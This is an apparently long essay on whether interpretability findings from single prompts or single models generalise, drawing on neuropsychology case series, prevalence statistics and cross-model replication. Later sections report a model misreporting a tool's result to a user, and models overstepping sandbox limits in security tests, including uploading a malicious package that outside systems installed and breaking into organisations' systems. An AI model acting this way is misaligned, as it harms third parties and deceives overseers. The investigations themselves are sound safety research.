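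The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even when Makou and colleagues repeated the search with words of the same frequency, they got different circuits that did the same job. Some connections are interchangeable, and small differences in the data can change which ones the search selects.

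To check that their tests could have detected a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference.

In Rai and colleagues' data, overlap also seems to be a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

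Overlap is more useful when researchers know how much to expect from noise alone. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this for prompts that ask a model to rate pieces of text. It split prompts with identically worded instructions into two halves, found a circuit for each half, and compared the two circuits. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, they overlapped by 65–70%. After the instructions were reworded, the new circuit overlapped with the original by 74.9%. Rewording made no more difference than using different prompts, so the 74.9% figure doesn't show that a quarter of the circuit depends on the wording.

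The two studies changed different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues. New instructions leave the text and the judgement the same. Changing the grammar of a sentence can change which noun the verb has to agree with, and reversing two names changes which position holds the answer. It's not surprising that a model processes these prompts differently, even if a person would describe the task the same way.

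Some components also stay the same under larger changes to the prompt. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, 73% of the attention heads identified for a task were the same for both kinds of prompt. On the country–capital task, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted words related to cities with both kinds of prompt.

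### What one prompt can stand for

A finding from one prompt generalises most safely to prompts with the same template but different names or numbers. Wu and colleagues found that such prompts usually have similar circuits. This suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably also use the state as an intermediate step if Dallas were replaced with another city. Patel and colleagues' results on 100 questions about capitals support this in a different model. A question about Oakland needs different features, so the prediction is only that those features would play the same role.

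Whether a description of a mechanism is likely to hold on a new template depends on its content. "This head copies the answer to the output" may well still hold when the order of the names changes, while "this head finds the answer by looking for the second name" probably won't. A description can also be so broad that it holds on every prompt, like a list of the MLP blocks that Gemma uses for every task. Researchers should therefore check both that a claim holds on related prompts and that it fails on unrelated ones.

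Intervening on a second prompt is usually a better way to check for the same mechanism than comparing the two prompts' graphs. For example, researchers could ask Claude "Which city is the capital of the state where Dallas is?" and see whether swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones still produces "Sacramento". If it does, the two prompts share at least that step, even if their graphs look different. If it doesn't, the intervention may have been too weak, so the researchers should trace the second prompt separately before concluding that it uses another mechanism.

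Testing on a single new prompt can also make a good circuit look terrible. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so the score can be extreme when the full model's effect is very small. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the difference is only 0.2, but the faithfulness score is 21, and a perfect score is 1. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores on individual prompts arose in this way. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections came within 0.27 of a perfect score, but some larger circuits missed it by around 80. When the model has only a weak preference between two answers, researchers should report the difference in effects alongside the ratio.

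Lindsey and colleagues' Oakland prompt differs from their Dallas prompt only in the city, so it provides little evidence about whether the same mechanism appears when a question mentions the city first, leaves out the word "state", or asks for something other than a capital.

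## How many cases a general claim needs

To support a claim about all questions like the Dallas one, researchers need more than two prompts. The number depends on how strong the claim is, how they chose the prompts, and how much the prompts have in common. Neuropsychologists debated similar issues when many began studying series of patients instead of single patients.

### From single cases to case series

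Broca kept collecting patients after Leborgne, and neuropsychologists have often described several patients in one paper. A case series is more systematic. Schwartz and Dell (2010), in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, describe it as giving the same tests to a sample of related patients to understand how and why they differ. A group study averages over those differences, treating them as noise.

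Michael McCloskey, who had defended single cases with Caramazza, asked in 1993 what analysing patients together could add once researchers had studied each one individually. Schwartz and Dell replied that some patterns exist only across patients.

One example comes from picture naming. Some people with aphasia make almost only errors of meaning, such as "dog" for a cat, while others mostly produce nonwords. In 1997 Dell, Schwartz and colleagues plotted both kinds of error against overall accuracy for 21 patients. Mildly impaired patients made mostly errors of meaning. As accuracy fell, these errors became more common and then rarer, while nonwords kept increasing. Different amounts of the same damage could therefore explain much of the contrast between two patients who seem to have different faults.

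In 2006, a larger series of 94 patients corrected the first series, which had corrected an impression from single cases. Some patients named pictures badly but produced far fewer nonwords than their accuracy predicted. The researchers' model of naming now had two connection strengths that damage could reduce, one between meanings and words and one between words and sounds.

### Predictions that no single case can test

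Nickels and colleagues give the example of an early version of this theory, which implied that patients who make more errors of meaning should also have a larger share of real words among their sound-related errors. A single patient provides one pair of numbers, which fits a positive correlation, a negative one, or none. The prediction failed when Nickels and Howard tested it on a series of patients.

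The 94-patient series tested a different prediction, about errors such as saying "mat" or "sat" when naming a cat. In the model, a speaker can make such an error by choosing the wrong word, which should then be a noun like the target. A speaker can also choose the right word but get its sounds wrong, which could produce a word of any part of speech. The model therefore predicted that nouns would make up a larger share of these errors in patients whose word–sound connections were strong relative to their meaning–word connections. Schwartz and Dell report this trend.

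A worked example can also suggest a prediction about how two quantities vary together across prompts. In the Dallas example, if the two-step route and the shortcut both contribute to the answer, suppressing the intermediate state should harm performance less on prompts where the shortcut is stronger. The Dallas prompt provides only one data point, so to test the prediction, researchers would have to measure the shortcut's strength and the effect of suppression in the same way on many prompts.

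### Is a series better than a single case?

Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, consider case series generally superior to single-case studies. They would now study a patient alone only if they could not find a similar patient. Patients vary, and a researcher who studies only one cannot estimate by how much.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues give the example of J.H., who read made-up words poorly but did not have the general problem with speech sounds that usually accompanies this. He seems to be a counterexample to the theory that the sound problem causes the reading problem, but he may have been only a mild case. He scored 58% on a standard test of made-up words. In a series of 12 patients who took the same test, the best score was also 58%, and the others ranged from 0% to 54%. Lambon Ralph and colleagues say that unless everyone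 takes the same tests of speech sounds, there is no clear way to decide how strong a counterexample J.H. is.

A series of cases can also show how unusual a pattern is. Earlier research had reported that people with Broca's aphasia handle irregular past tenses better than regular ones. When Lambon Ralph, Patterson and others screened 50 such patients, only 10 met their criterion for this pattern.

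The title of their paper comes from their colleague Eleanor Saffran's worry that an endless string of single-case studies would never lead to general conclusions. Researchers rarely give two patients the same tests, so when two reports disagree, it is often hard to tell whether the patients themselves differed. Attribution graphs are similarly hard to compare when teams use different features, pruning thresholds and intervention strengths.

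Nickels and colleagues think neither single-case studies nor case series should be privileged. Researchers who study a single case can use many kinds of test to investigate one question, and those who study a series give up some of that depth in practice. Nickels and colleagues also think it is a mistake to dismiss as an outlier someone like H.B., who read made-up words normally despite a severe problem with speech sounds.

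Nickels and colleagues disagree most sharply with Schwartz and Dell about what to do with patients who don't fit the model. In the 94-patient series, nine patients made almost exclusively errors of meaning, which the model did not predict. The researchers gave extra tests to the patients who deviated and found that some also had a problem with meaning itself. Other deviations came from the way the model handled missing responses, and three patients remained unexplained. Nickels and colleagues object that patients who fit the model might have the same problem with meaning, in which case it would not explain why the others deviated. They want researchers to give every follow-up test to every patient. This is hard to do in a hospital, but running every follow-up test on every prompt is usually feasible, so interpretability researchers have little excuse for examining only the prompts that don't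 fit their explanation.

### Which cases belong in a series

Tim Shallice argued that how researchers choose patients limits what a series of cases can show about the normal mind. They can start from a broad diagnosis, such as aphasia, or from a narrower one based on theory, such as semantic dementia, in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. They can also choose patients with damage to a particular brain region, which they either select in advance or take from an earlier group study. Shallice thinks a series selected by region can help to establish a proposed syndrome or split it into several. Rice and colleagues' series of 64 stroke patients is an example of this kind.

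Researchers can choose prompts in similar ways. Choosing by wording, such as all questions about the capital of a city's state, shows how often the model uses a mechanism for that kind of question. Choosing by internal activity, such as all prompts on which the "Texas" features are active, is closer to choosing patients by their lesions and shows what else those features do.

Researchers testing a causal claim should not choose cases by whether they show the supposed effect. Crisp and Lambon Ralph recruited people who read made-up words badly and concluded that problems with speech sounds caused the difficulty. Nickels and colleagues point out that this sample could never have included H.B. The study needed to recruit people who had problems with speech sounds, however well they read. Similarly, a team that traces only the prompts a model answers correctly will never see cases where the mechanism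 operates and the answer is wrong.

### Repeating a case, adding similar ones, and trying to break the claim

Repeating an intervention on the same prompt gives the same result, unlike retesting a patient, which can rule out a bad day as the cause of the first result. Repeating the analysis with different tools, such as a newly trained set of features, is more useful, but it only strengthens the claim about that prompt.

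Similar prompts, such as the Dallas question with other cities, provide evidence about how common a mechanism is, but only for questions with that wording. To support a broader claim, researchers need prompts on which a narrower claim would probably fail.

Suppose that under a broad account the mechanism operates on 95% of questions about state capitals, whatever the wording, while under a narrow account it operates on 95% of those with the original wording but only 20% of the others. Finding it on another question with the original wording doesn't favour either account, because that result is equally likely under both. Finding it on a question with a new wording favours the broad account by 0.95/0.20, or about 5 to 1, and three independent results like this favour it by about 107 to 1. Not finding it on a question with a new wording favours the narrow account by 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1.

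Prompts chosen to break a claim are a poor guide to how often it holds, because they are harder than typical prompts. Researchers should count them separately from a random sample.

### What an unbroken run of successes shows

Suppose researchers draw *n* prompts at random from some population and find the mechanism on all of them. If its prevalence is *p*, the probability of this result is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* that would make the result only 5% likely:

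*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any lower prevalence would make an unbroken run even less likely.

| Prompts, all successful | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single success is therefore compatible with a mechanism that operates on one prompt in 20. Five successes out of five are enough to claim that the mechanism operates on most prompts. Claiming "nearly all" requires about 59 successes without a failure, and no number of successes can establish "always". In a small sample, one failure noticeably reduces the lower bound, from 74% for ten successes out of ten to 61% for nine out of ten.

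These bounds assume a random draw. If the researchers looked through many prompts and published the ones that worked, the calculation doesn't apply.

The bounds also apply only to the population the prompts came from. Patel and colleagues found a group of features for the intermediate place on 97 of their 100 capital-city questions. If those questions are a random sample of questions with the same form, the lower bound for that form is about 92%. The result is much weaker evidence about questions with other wordings.

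### Prompts that share a template

Researchers often produce hundreds of prompts by filling a few templates with different names. If circuits depend on the template, as Wu and colleagues found, then prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and each additional one adds less information. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

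effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of prompts, *m* is the number from each template, and the correlation ρ describes how similar the outcomes are for two prompts from the same template. If ρ is 0, sharing a template makes no difference, so the effective number of prompts is *n*. If ρ is 1, all prompts from a template have the same outcome, so the effective number is the number of templates.

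With 100 prompts from five templates and ρ = 0.8, the effective number of prompts is 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 6. If all 100 prompts succeed, the lower bound on prevalence is roughly 61%, compared with 97% for 100 independent prompts. Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly helps, because even 10,000 would give an effective number of just over 6. With 50 templates and two prompts from each, the effective number is about 56 and the lower bound is about 95%.

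The correction matters only if the claim extends beyond the sampled templates. It is also approximate. When every prompt succeeds, the results have no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count templates rather than prompts.

### Test items are a sample too

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language research for a similar mistake in 1973. Suppose an experimenter asks people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns happen to be unusually easy. Nearly everyone will read the nouns faster, and testing more people will make the difference look more reliable, even though it comes from the particular words chosen. The experimenter has treated the people as a sample but the words as the whole language, which Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

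Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate. Clark's critique changed how researchers analyse these experiments, although *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999) argues that many had misunderstood it. Language researchers now commonly treat each item as a random draw in their statistical models, which lets them generalise to material they did not test, as *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension* explains.

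Matching the items in the two conditions makes the bias much smaller. Most interventions on a language model have ideal matching because researchers compare results on the same prompt with and without the change, so an easy prompt can't create a false effect. But the effect may still be specific to that prompt, so researchers who want to generalise should treat both prompts and templates as samples.

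### Allowing for false positives

The lower bounds above assume that researchers never find the mechanism where it is absent. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*. They argue that psychologists and neuroscientists should usually test for an effect in each participant separately and then estimate the share of people who have it, instead of testing only the average. According to *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, the same method works for neural networks and other sampled units, so a prompt can take the place of a participant.

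Let α be the false positive rate of the test on each case, and γ the share of the population in which the test correctly detects an effect. The probability that a randomly chosen case tests positive is:

θ = (1 − γ)α + γ

Solving for γ gives (θ − α) / (1 − α). In one of their simulations, 32 of 50 participants tested positive with α = 0.05. The observed rate of 0.64 gives an estimate of 0.59/0.95, or 62%, and their Bayesian method gives a 96% interval from 47% to 76%. Positive and negative effects in the simulated population averaged to zero, so the usual test of the mean detected no effect. Averaging an ablation's effect over prompts could similarly hide a mechanism if the component raises the probability of the right answer on some prompts and lowers it on others.

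False positives matter most when there is only one case. If a test has a 5% false positive rate, a single positive result has a 5% chance of occurring even if the mechanism never does, so the lower bound on how often the mechanism occurs falls from 5% to zero. With ten successes out of ten, the bound falls only from 74% to 73%. A test that predicts a specific, unlikely output, such as "Sacramento" for the Dallas question, has a much lower false positive rate.

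Ince and colleagues stress that γ is the prevalence of correct positive results in a particular experiment, which may be lower than the true prevalence because the test can miss small effects. Their method can also compare two populations. In a simulated example, 45 of 60 people in one group and 11 of 40 in another tested positive, so the estimated difference in prevalence was 49 percentage points, with a 96% interval from 29 to 67. Interpretability researchers could use the same calculation to compare prompts in their original wording with reworded prompts, provided that each prompt comes from a different template.

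### A case series of failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out something close to a case series in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected wrong answers to standard benchmarks, mostly from small Qwen3 language models. For each answer, they identified the token where it first went wrong and a better alternative, then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the model to see which words of the prompt had favoured each token.

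In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The analysis suggested that the word "commas" in the instructions did almost nothing to suppress the comma.

On its own, the comma example suggests that the model fails by neglecting the relevant part of its instructions. Tan and colleagues compared 20 failures on the same instruction-following benchmark and attributed 14 to neglect of relevant words alone, one to excessive weight on irrelevant words, and five to both. The other cases were needed to show that the comma example was typical.

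They also looked for types of failure in 57 cases from the smallest model (21 from instruction following, 19 from programming and 17 from mathematics). The influence of the prompt's words seemed to explain the error in 34 of these. For the other 23, the researchers analysed attribution graphs in more detail and recorded how the preference for the wrong token built up from layer to layer. An algorithm sorted these profiles into groups of 13, 7 and 3. But when they sorted the same cases by where the preference came from, the new groups matched the old ones no better than chance (the adjusted Rand index was −0.004, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones).

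This is weak evidence that distinct types of failure don't exist, because there are only 23 cases and the graphs sum all the activity at each position in a layer, which would hide differences between features. But it does show that a researcher who had traced one of the 23 in detail could not have put it in a clear category and assumed that the others in that category worked the same way.

Tan and colleagues found regularities across all 23 cases. For example, influence from the rest of the text was greatest in the middle layers, and the largest shifts usually came near the end of the model. If the 23 were a random sample, a pattern present in all of them would have a prevalence of at least 88%. However, they were cases that a simpler analysis had failed to explain, and all of them had passed strict filters. Only 17% to 41% of failures passed, depending on the benchmark. The rest were often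 excluded because the researchers could not find an alternative token that corrected the failure.

All 23 cases were failures, so the pattern may just be how this model processes any text. Lambon Ralph and colleagues note that most case series in cognitive neuropsychology include healthy controls. The equivalent here would be prompts the same model answered correctly.

The categories also depended partly on judgement. When two annotators classified the programming cases by whether the analysis explained the failure, they agreed on 47% at first and 88% after discussing their definitions. A team with only one case would have had little chance to discover that its definitions were unclear.

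### Following up one traced prompt

A team that has traced the Dallas prompt could follow it up as follows:

1. **Define the claim and the test.** The claim might be that the model uses an intermediate state on questions that ask for the capital of a city's state. A prompt passes if swapping the features for its state with those for another makes the model name the other state's capital. The team should fix the layers and the strength of the intervention on separate practice prompts.
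2. **Draw a random sample.** The team collects 60 different wordings, preferably from people who have not seen the graph, and pairs each with a randomly chosen city. Sixty prompts from three templates would count as only about four if ρ were 0.8. The sample should include questions that the model gets wrong.
3. **Run the same test on every prompt.** The team also swaps in random features of similar strength to estimate the false positive rate. If 52 of the 60 prompts pass and false positives are negligible, the estimated prevalence is 87%, with a lower bound of 77%.
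4. **Trace some failures and some successes.** The team makes full graphs for the eight prompts that failed and for eight randomly chosen prompts that passed. If the failures have a strong shortcut, the team can check whether the successes have one too.
5. **Try to break the claim.** The team writes another set of prompts on which the mechanism seems likely to fail, and reports the results separately. One could ask about Kansas City, Missouri, because the city's name might lead the model straight to Kansas and its capital, Topeka.

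Schwartz and Dell warn that a good case series of patients takes formidable resources, and that only a few institutions may be able to afford one. For a language model, the 60 interventions take little effort. Most of the work is reading the 16 graphs, which would take a researcher roughly two to four days at one or two hours per graph.

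## Explaining one case and generalising across models

A random sample of 60 prompts can show how often a model uses a mechanism, but it is much less useful for finding out why the model gave one user a strange answer. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed the difference between these aims since the 1890s.

### Laws and particular cases

In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished two kinds of research. In nomothetic research, people look for laws or generalisations that hold across cases, while in idiographic research they try to explain one case. A geologist can study what makes volcanoes erupt in general, or what happened at Vesuvius in AD 79. Windelband thought researchers could study the same subject in both ways.

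The American psychologist Gordon Allport brought these terms into the study of personality in the 1930s. He thought psychologists who measured everyone on the same traits were missing how the traits fit together in each person. He later published a study of a single woman, based on about 300 of her letters.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar gave this concern a mathematical basis. Results about differences between people describe how each person varies over time only if the process is ergodic, which roughly means that everyone follows the same statistical model and that its averages and variances stay constant over time. People rarely meet these conditions. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

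The same thing can happen with prompts. Copy-suppression heads, for example, have more to suppress when the model strongly favours a name. They could therefore be more active on prompts where the model is confident in the right name, even though they reduce that confidence on every prompt. A researcher who only compared prompts might conclude that these heads help, but intervening on one prompt would reveal the mistake.

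### Persons, populations and mechanisms

Lundh separates psychological research into research on persons, populations and mechanisms, and warns against using one kind to answer questions that need another. For example, researchers look for risk factors in a population to find out why some adolescents injure themselves and others don't. They have to follow one person's feelings over time to find out what leads that person to do it at a particular moment. The question of why pain doesn't deter these adolescents is about mechanisms, and researchers have studied it by measuring pain thresholds in the laboratory.

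Lundh's critic Lamiell argues that causes operate only in individuals, so population studies are a kind of demography rather than psychology. Lundh replies that raising the probability of recovery in a population is a causal effect too. Similarly, if ablating a head lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% over 1,000 prompts, the head has a causal effect on accuracy over that set of prompts.

In Lundh's scheme, researchers choose whether to study individuals or populations, and separately whether to explain the whole person or the mechanisms inside the person. Neuroscience case studies and worked examples both explain mechanisms in individual cases. Li and Subramani's task circuits also describe mechanisms, but they come from a population of prompts.

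Lundh calls Broca's way of generalising from a series of patients theoretical generalisation. The cases support a theory about how a mechanism works, and the theory then applies wherever that mechanism exists. A worked example can support a general claim in the same way. If a head copies a name because of how its weights transform whatever it attends to, it should also copy the name on other prompts where it attends to one. Estimating how often it attends to a name still requires a sample of prompts.

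Researchers can also pursue both aims in one study. Lundh describes methods for finding patterns within each person before looking for patterns that people share. Franco and colleagues similarly traced each indirect object identification prompt separately and then grouped the circuits.

### Why did the model report 491?

Researchers sometimes want to explain only one output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported what its tools returned. In one transcript, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. An initial analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to deceive the user.

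Anthropic built an attribution graph for the answer and found two competing routes. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, which was stronger, ran from an answer the model had already calculated while reading the question, through a feature for numbers ending in 91. Anthropic concluded that the model reported 491 because it attended to this earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

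Features related to deception became active on the tokens after "491", too late to have caused the model to write that number. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. For the token after "491", the oracle's description included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the original model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic therefore thinks the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it.

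This is a plausible account of where the number came from, and it corrected the first impression that the active features had given. But it explains only one episode, so it doesn't show that the model's other misreports arose in the same way. The system card also doesn't describe any experiment that suppressed the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492, so the explanation is less well tested than the one for the Dallas prompt. If the model had represented an intention to deceive before answering, the trained features might have missed it.

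Other prompts could help here only as controls. The researchers could change the tool's result to 500, or give the model a problem that it can't solve without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should still report 491 in the first case and copy the tool's result in the second. These prompts don't need to be typical, because their purpose is to distinguish between explanations of the original transcript.

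### Rerunning an incident

In September 2026, Anthropic used many such controls to investigate four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, the researchers edited the transcript at two points before the upload and ran the model again from there.

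At the second of these points, the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Although the signs made the model less sure that the internet was simulated, it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without them. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

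Another incident shows that a single run can be misleading even about why the model behaved as it did in that run. An internal research model had broken into other organisations' systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. The researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. When they replaced the name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. The real name may have been necessary for the model to stop, but it was rarely enough on its own.

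If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions. But if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

These reruns have limitations. Another model simulated the tool results. Each rerun also started partway through the transcript, so the model could see its own earlier misbehaviour and may have been continuing it.

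Evidence from inside the models was weaker. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, another method for describing a model's activity in words. Of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 had descriptions suggesting that it also represented the environment as real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the method can produce false descriptions. The company also searched the model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

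### From one reply to its cause in training

Tracing a surprising output can sometimes lead to a more general explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message from someone who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. According to Anthropic, an activation oracle's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian from the word "next" onwards, before the message mentioned vodka. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a control in which changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not remove the association with Russian.

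The researchers also examined four transcripts in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the model's activity reflected the other language long before it wrote in it. They report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the Russian case led them to malformed training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

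The Russian transcript alone could not have shown that faulty data were responsible. It gave the researchers a hypothesis, and the data were independent evidence for it. The explanation also covers switches to other languages. This is close to what Lundh means by generalising through theory, since the researchers could extend the explanation without knowing what share of prompts triggered the problem.

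### What two models can have in common

None of these investigations required another model to work in the same way. But Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that most interpretability research is nomothetic, because researchers hope that what they find in one model will hold in others. Trott adds that the field has no agreed principles for deciding when a finding will generalise. Models differ in architecture, training data and random initial parameter values, and nobody knows what a representative sample of them would look like.

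It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism in two models, because heads in the same position can do different jobs even if the models share an architecture and training data. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem with neurons in different animals, and they match cell types by features such as gene expression, function and connections. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence between models:

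| Correspondence | What the models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Each has a component that does the same job |
| Positional | The components are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | The components emerge at a similar point in training |
| Relational | The components interact with others in the same way |
| Configurational | The components correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activity |

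Researchers have found induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in models of various sizes. Across these models, the heads appear at similar relative depths, develop similarly during training, and work together with heads that attend to the previous token.

### The same head in 36 models

Trott tested positional and developmental correspondence on these previous-token heads. The test used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the token immediately before the current one:

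score = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ (attention from token *i* to token *i* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and the sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. If a head's attention to the previous token is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8. Trott calculated these scores on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in each model's training.

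At every model size, heads with high scores tended to emerge less than 1% of the way through training, after about 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens). A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, these heads showed only some tendency to be in the middle layers. A researcher who had studied one of these models could therefore have predicted when such a head would appear in another model much better than where it would appear.

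The timing results are convincing evidence for the broad claim that these heads emerge early, but high correlations between models' curves make the results look more precise than they are. The average correlation was 0.99 for two models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once at around the same time and then level off will be highly correlated, even if they differ in detail. With only 16 checkpoints, the time of the rise is also approximate.

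Larger models may score higher partly because Trott used the highest score among each model's heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so the highest score in Pythia-410M would tend to be higher even if the heads were otherwise similar. Trott also acknowledges measuring only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't fully establish functional correspondence, which Trott considers the minimum for saying that two models have the same mechanism.

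All 36 models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so they provide much less evidence for a claim about language models in general than 36 unrelated models would.

### Objections to looking for general mechanisms

Trott considers the objection that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it aims to explain particular cases rather than find general laws. Trott replies that generalisation wouldn't be a concern in that case, but that influential researchers have explicitly aimed to find universal circuits. The field would also progress much more slowly if every model needed a fresh explanation. This seems right about most circuit research, but investigations of single transcripts are useful even if their findings never generalise.

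Another objection is that automated tools will soon trace any new model, so nobody will need to predict what it contains. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how these models resemble and differ from each other. Being able to predict which models share a mechanism would also be a sign that researchers understand them.

Trott accepts that functional correspondence is probably the only kind strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function. But finding that they also emerge at the same time or interact with similar components would increase confidence that they are the same circuit, and differences can also be informative.

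Trott accepts that previous-token heads are simple and that the models were very similar. The test was meant to be easy, because if findings don't generalise even here, they are unlikely to generalise for more complicated mechanisms. This makes a failure more informative than a success, so the inconsistent positions are probably the more important result for anyone who wants to generalise from one model.

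Finally, most developers don't release multiple seeds or checkpoints from training, which makes generalisation hard to study. Trott replies that the difficulty doesn't make generalisation less important, and that researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2, another family of open models. But the available models are not a random sample, because developers built most of them for particular commercial or research purposes.

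### Repeating circuit tracing in other models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for certain open models, starting with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, later reported that attempts to repeat and extend the original work reproduced many of its findings, but with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. The mechanisms were also often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the group attributes to the models' smaller size.

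The Dallas example was among the findings that replicated. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activated "Texas" features and then features that promote "Austin". Its graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This suggests both functional and relational correspondence with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the match is more informative because the prompt was worded differently. But even if these two models were a random sample, finding the mechanism in both would only show, with 95% confidence, that at least 22% of models have it.

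Other researchers used the tools to find mechanisms that the original paper had not described. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has features that track where clauses end. It uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. The evidence for this finding includes interventions as well as a graph, since intervening on these features changed how the model continued the text.

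The interpretability company Goodfire ran a stricter test in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It applied circuit tracing to a behaviour in GPT-2 Small that Michael Hanna and colleagues had already explained in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many prompts and found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

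Goodfire built its graph from the 1711 prompt alone, selected the most influential features, and then examined them on about 100 prompts with different starting years. Some features promoted larger numbers, as expected, but several of these did so regardless of the starting year. One feature affected the predictions only when the starting year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14. A fairly influential feature also favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

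The features are probably narrow because they were chosen from one prompt. A graph for a war that started in 1750 might have contained different features, and Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts could produce a cleaner circuit. Two methods had also produced rather different descriptions of the same model. So if one team describes GPT-2 using neurons and another describes Gemma using learned features, their accounts may differ more because of the methods than because of the models.

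Using the same method on every model creates the opposite problem, because the method itself could make models look alike. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for particular combinations of numbers. Training a replacement network to use only a few features at a time may break the helix into these separate entries. If so, researchers could find lookup tables in one model after another without learning how any of them adds.

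They also describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Researchers have usually discovered structures like the helix by studying many related prompts together. A team that finds similar graphs in two models should therefore intervene on the original models, or use a method that doesn't depend on learned features, before concluding that the models share a mechanism.
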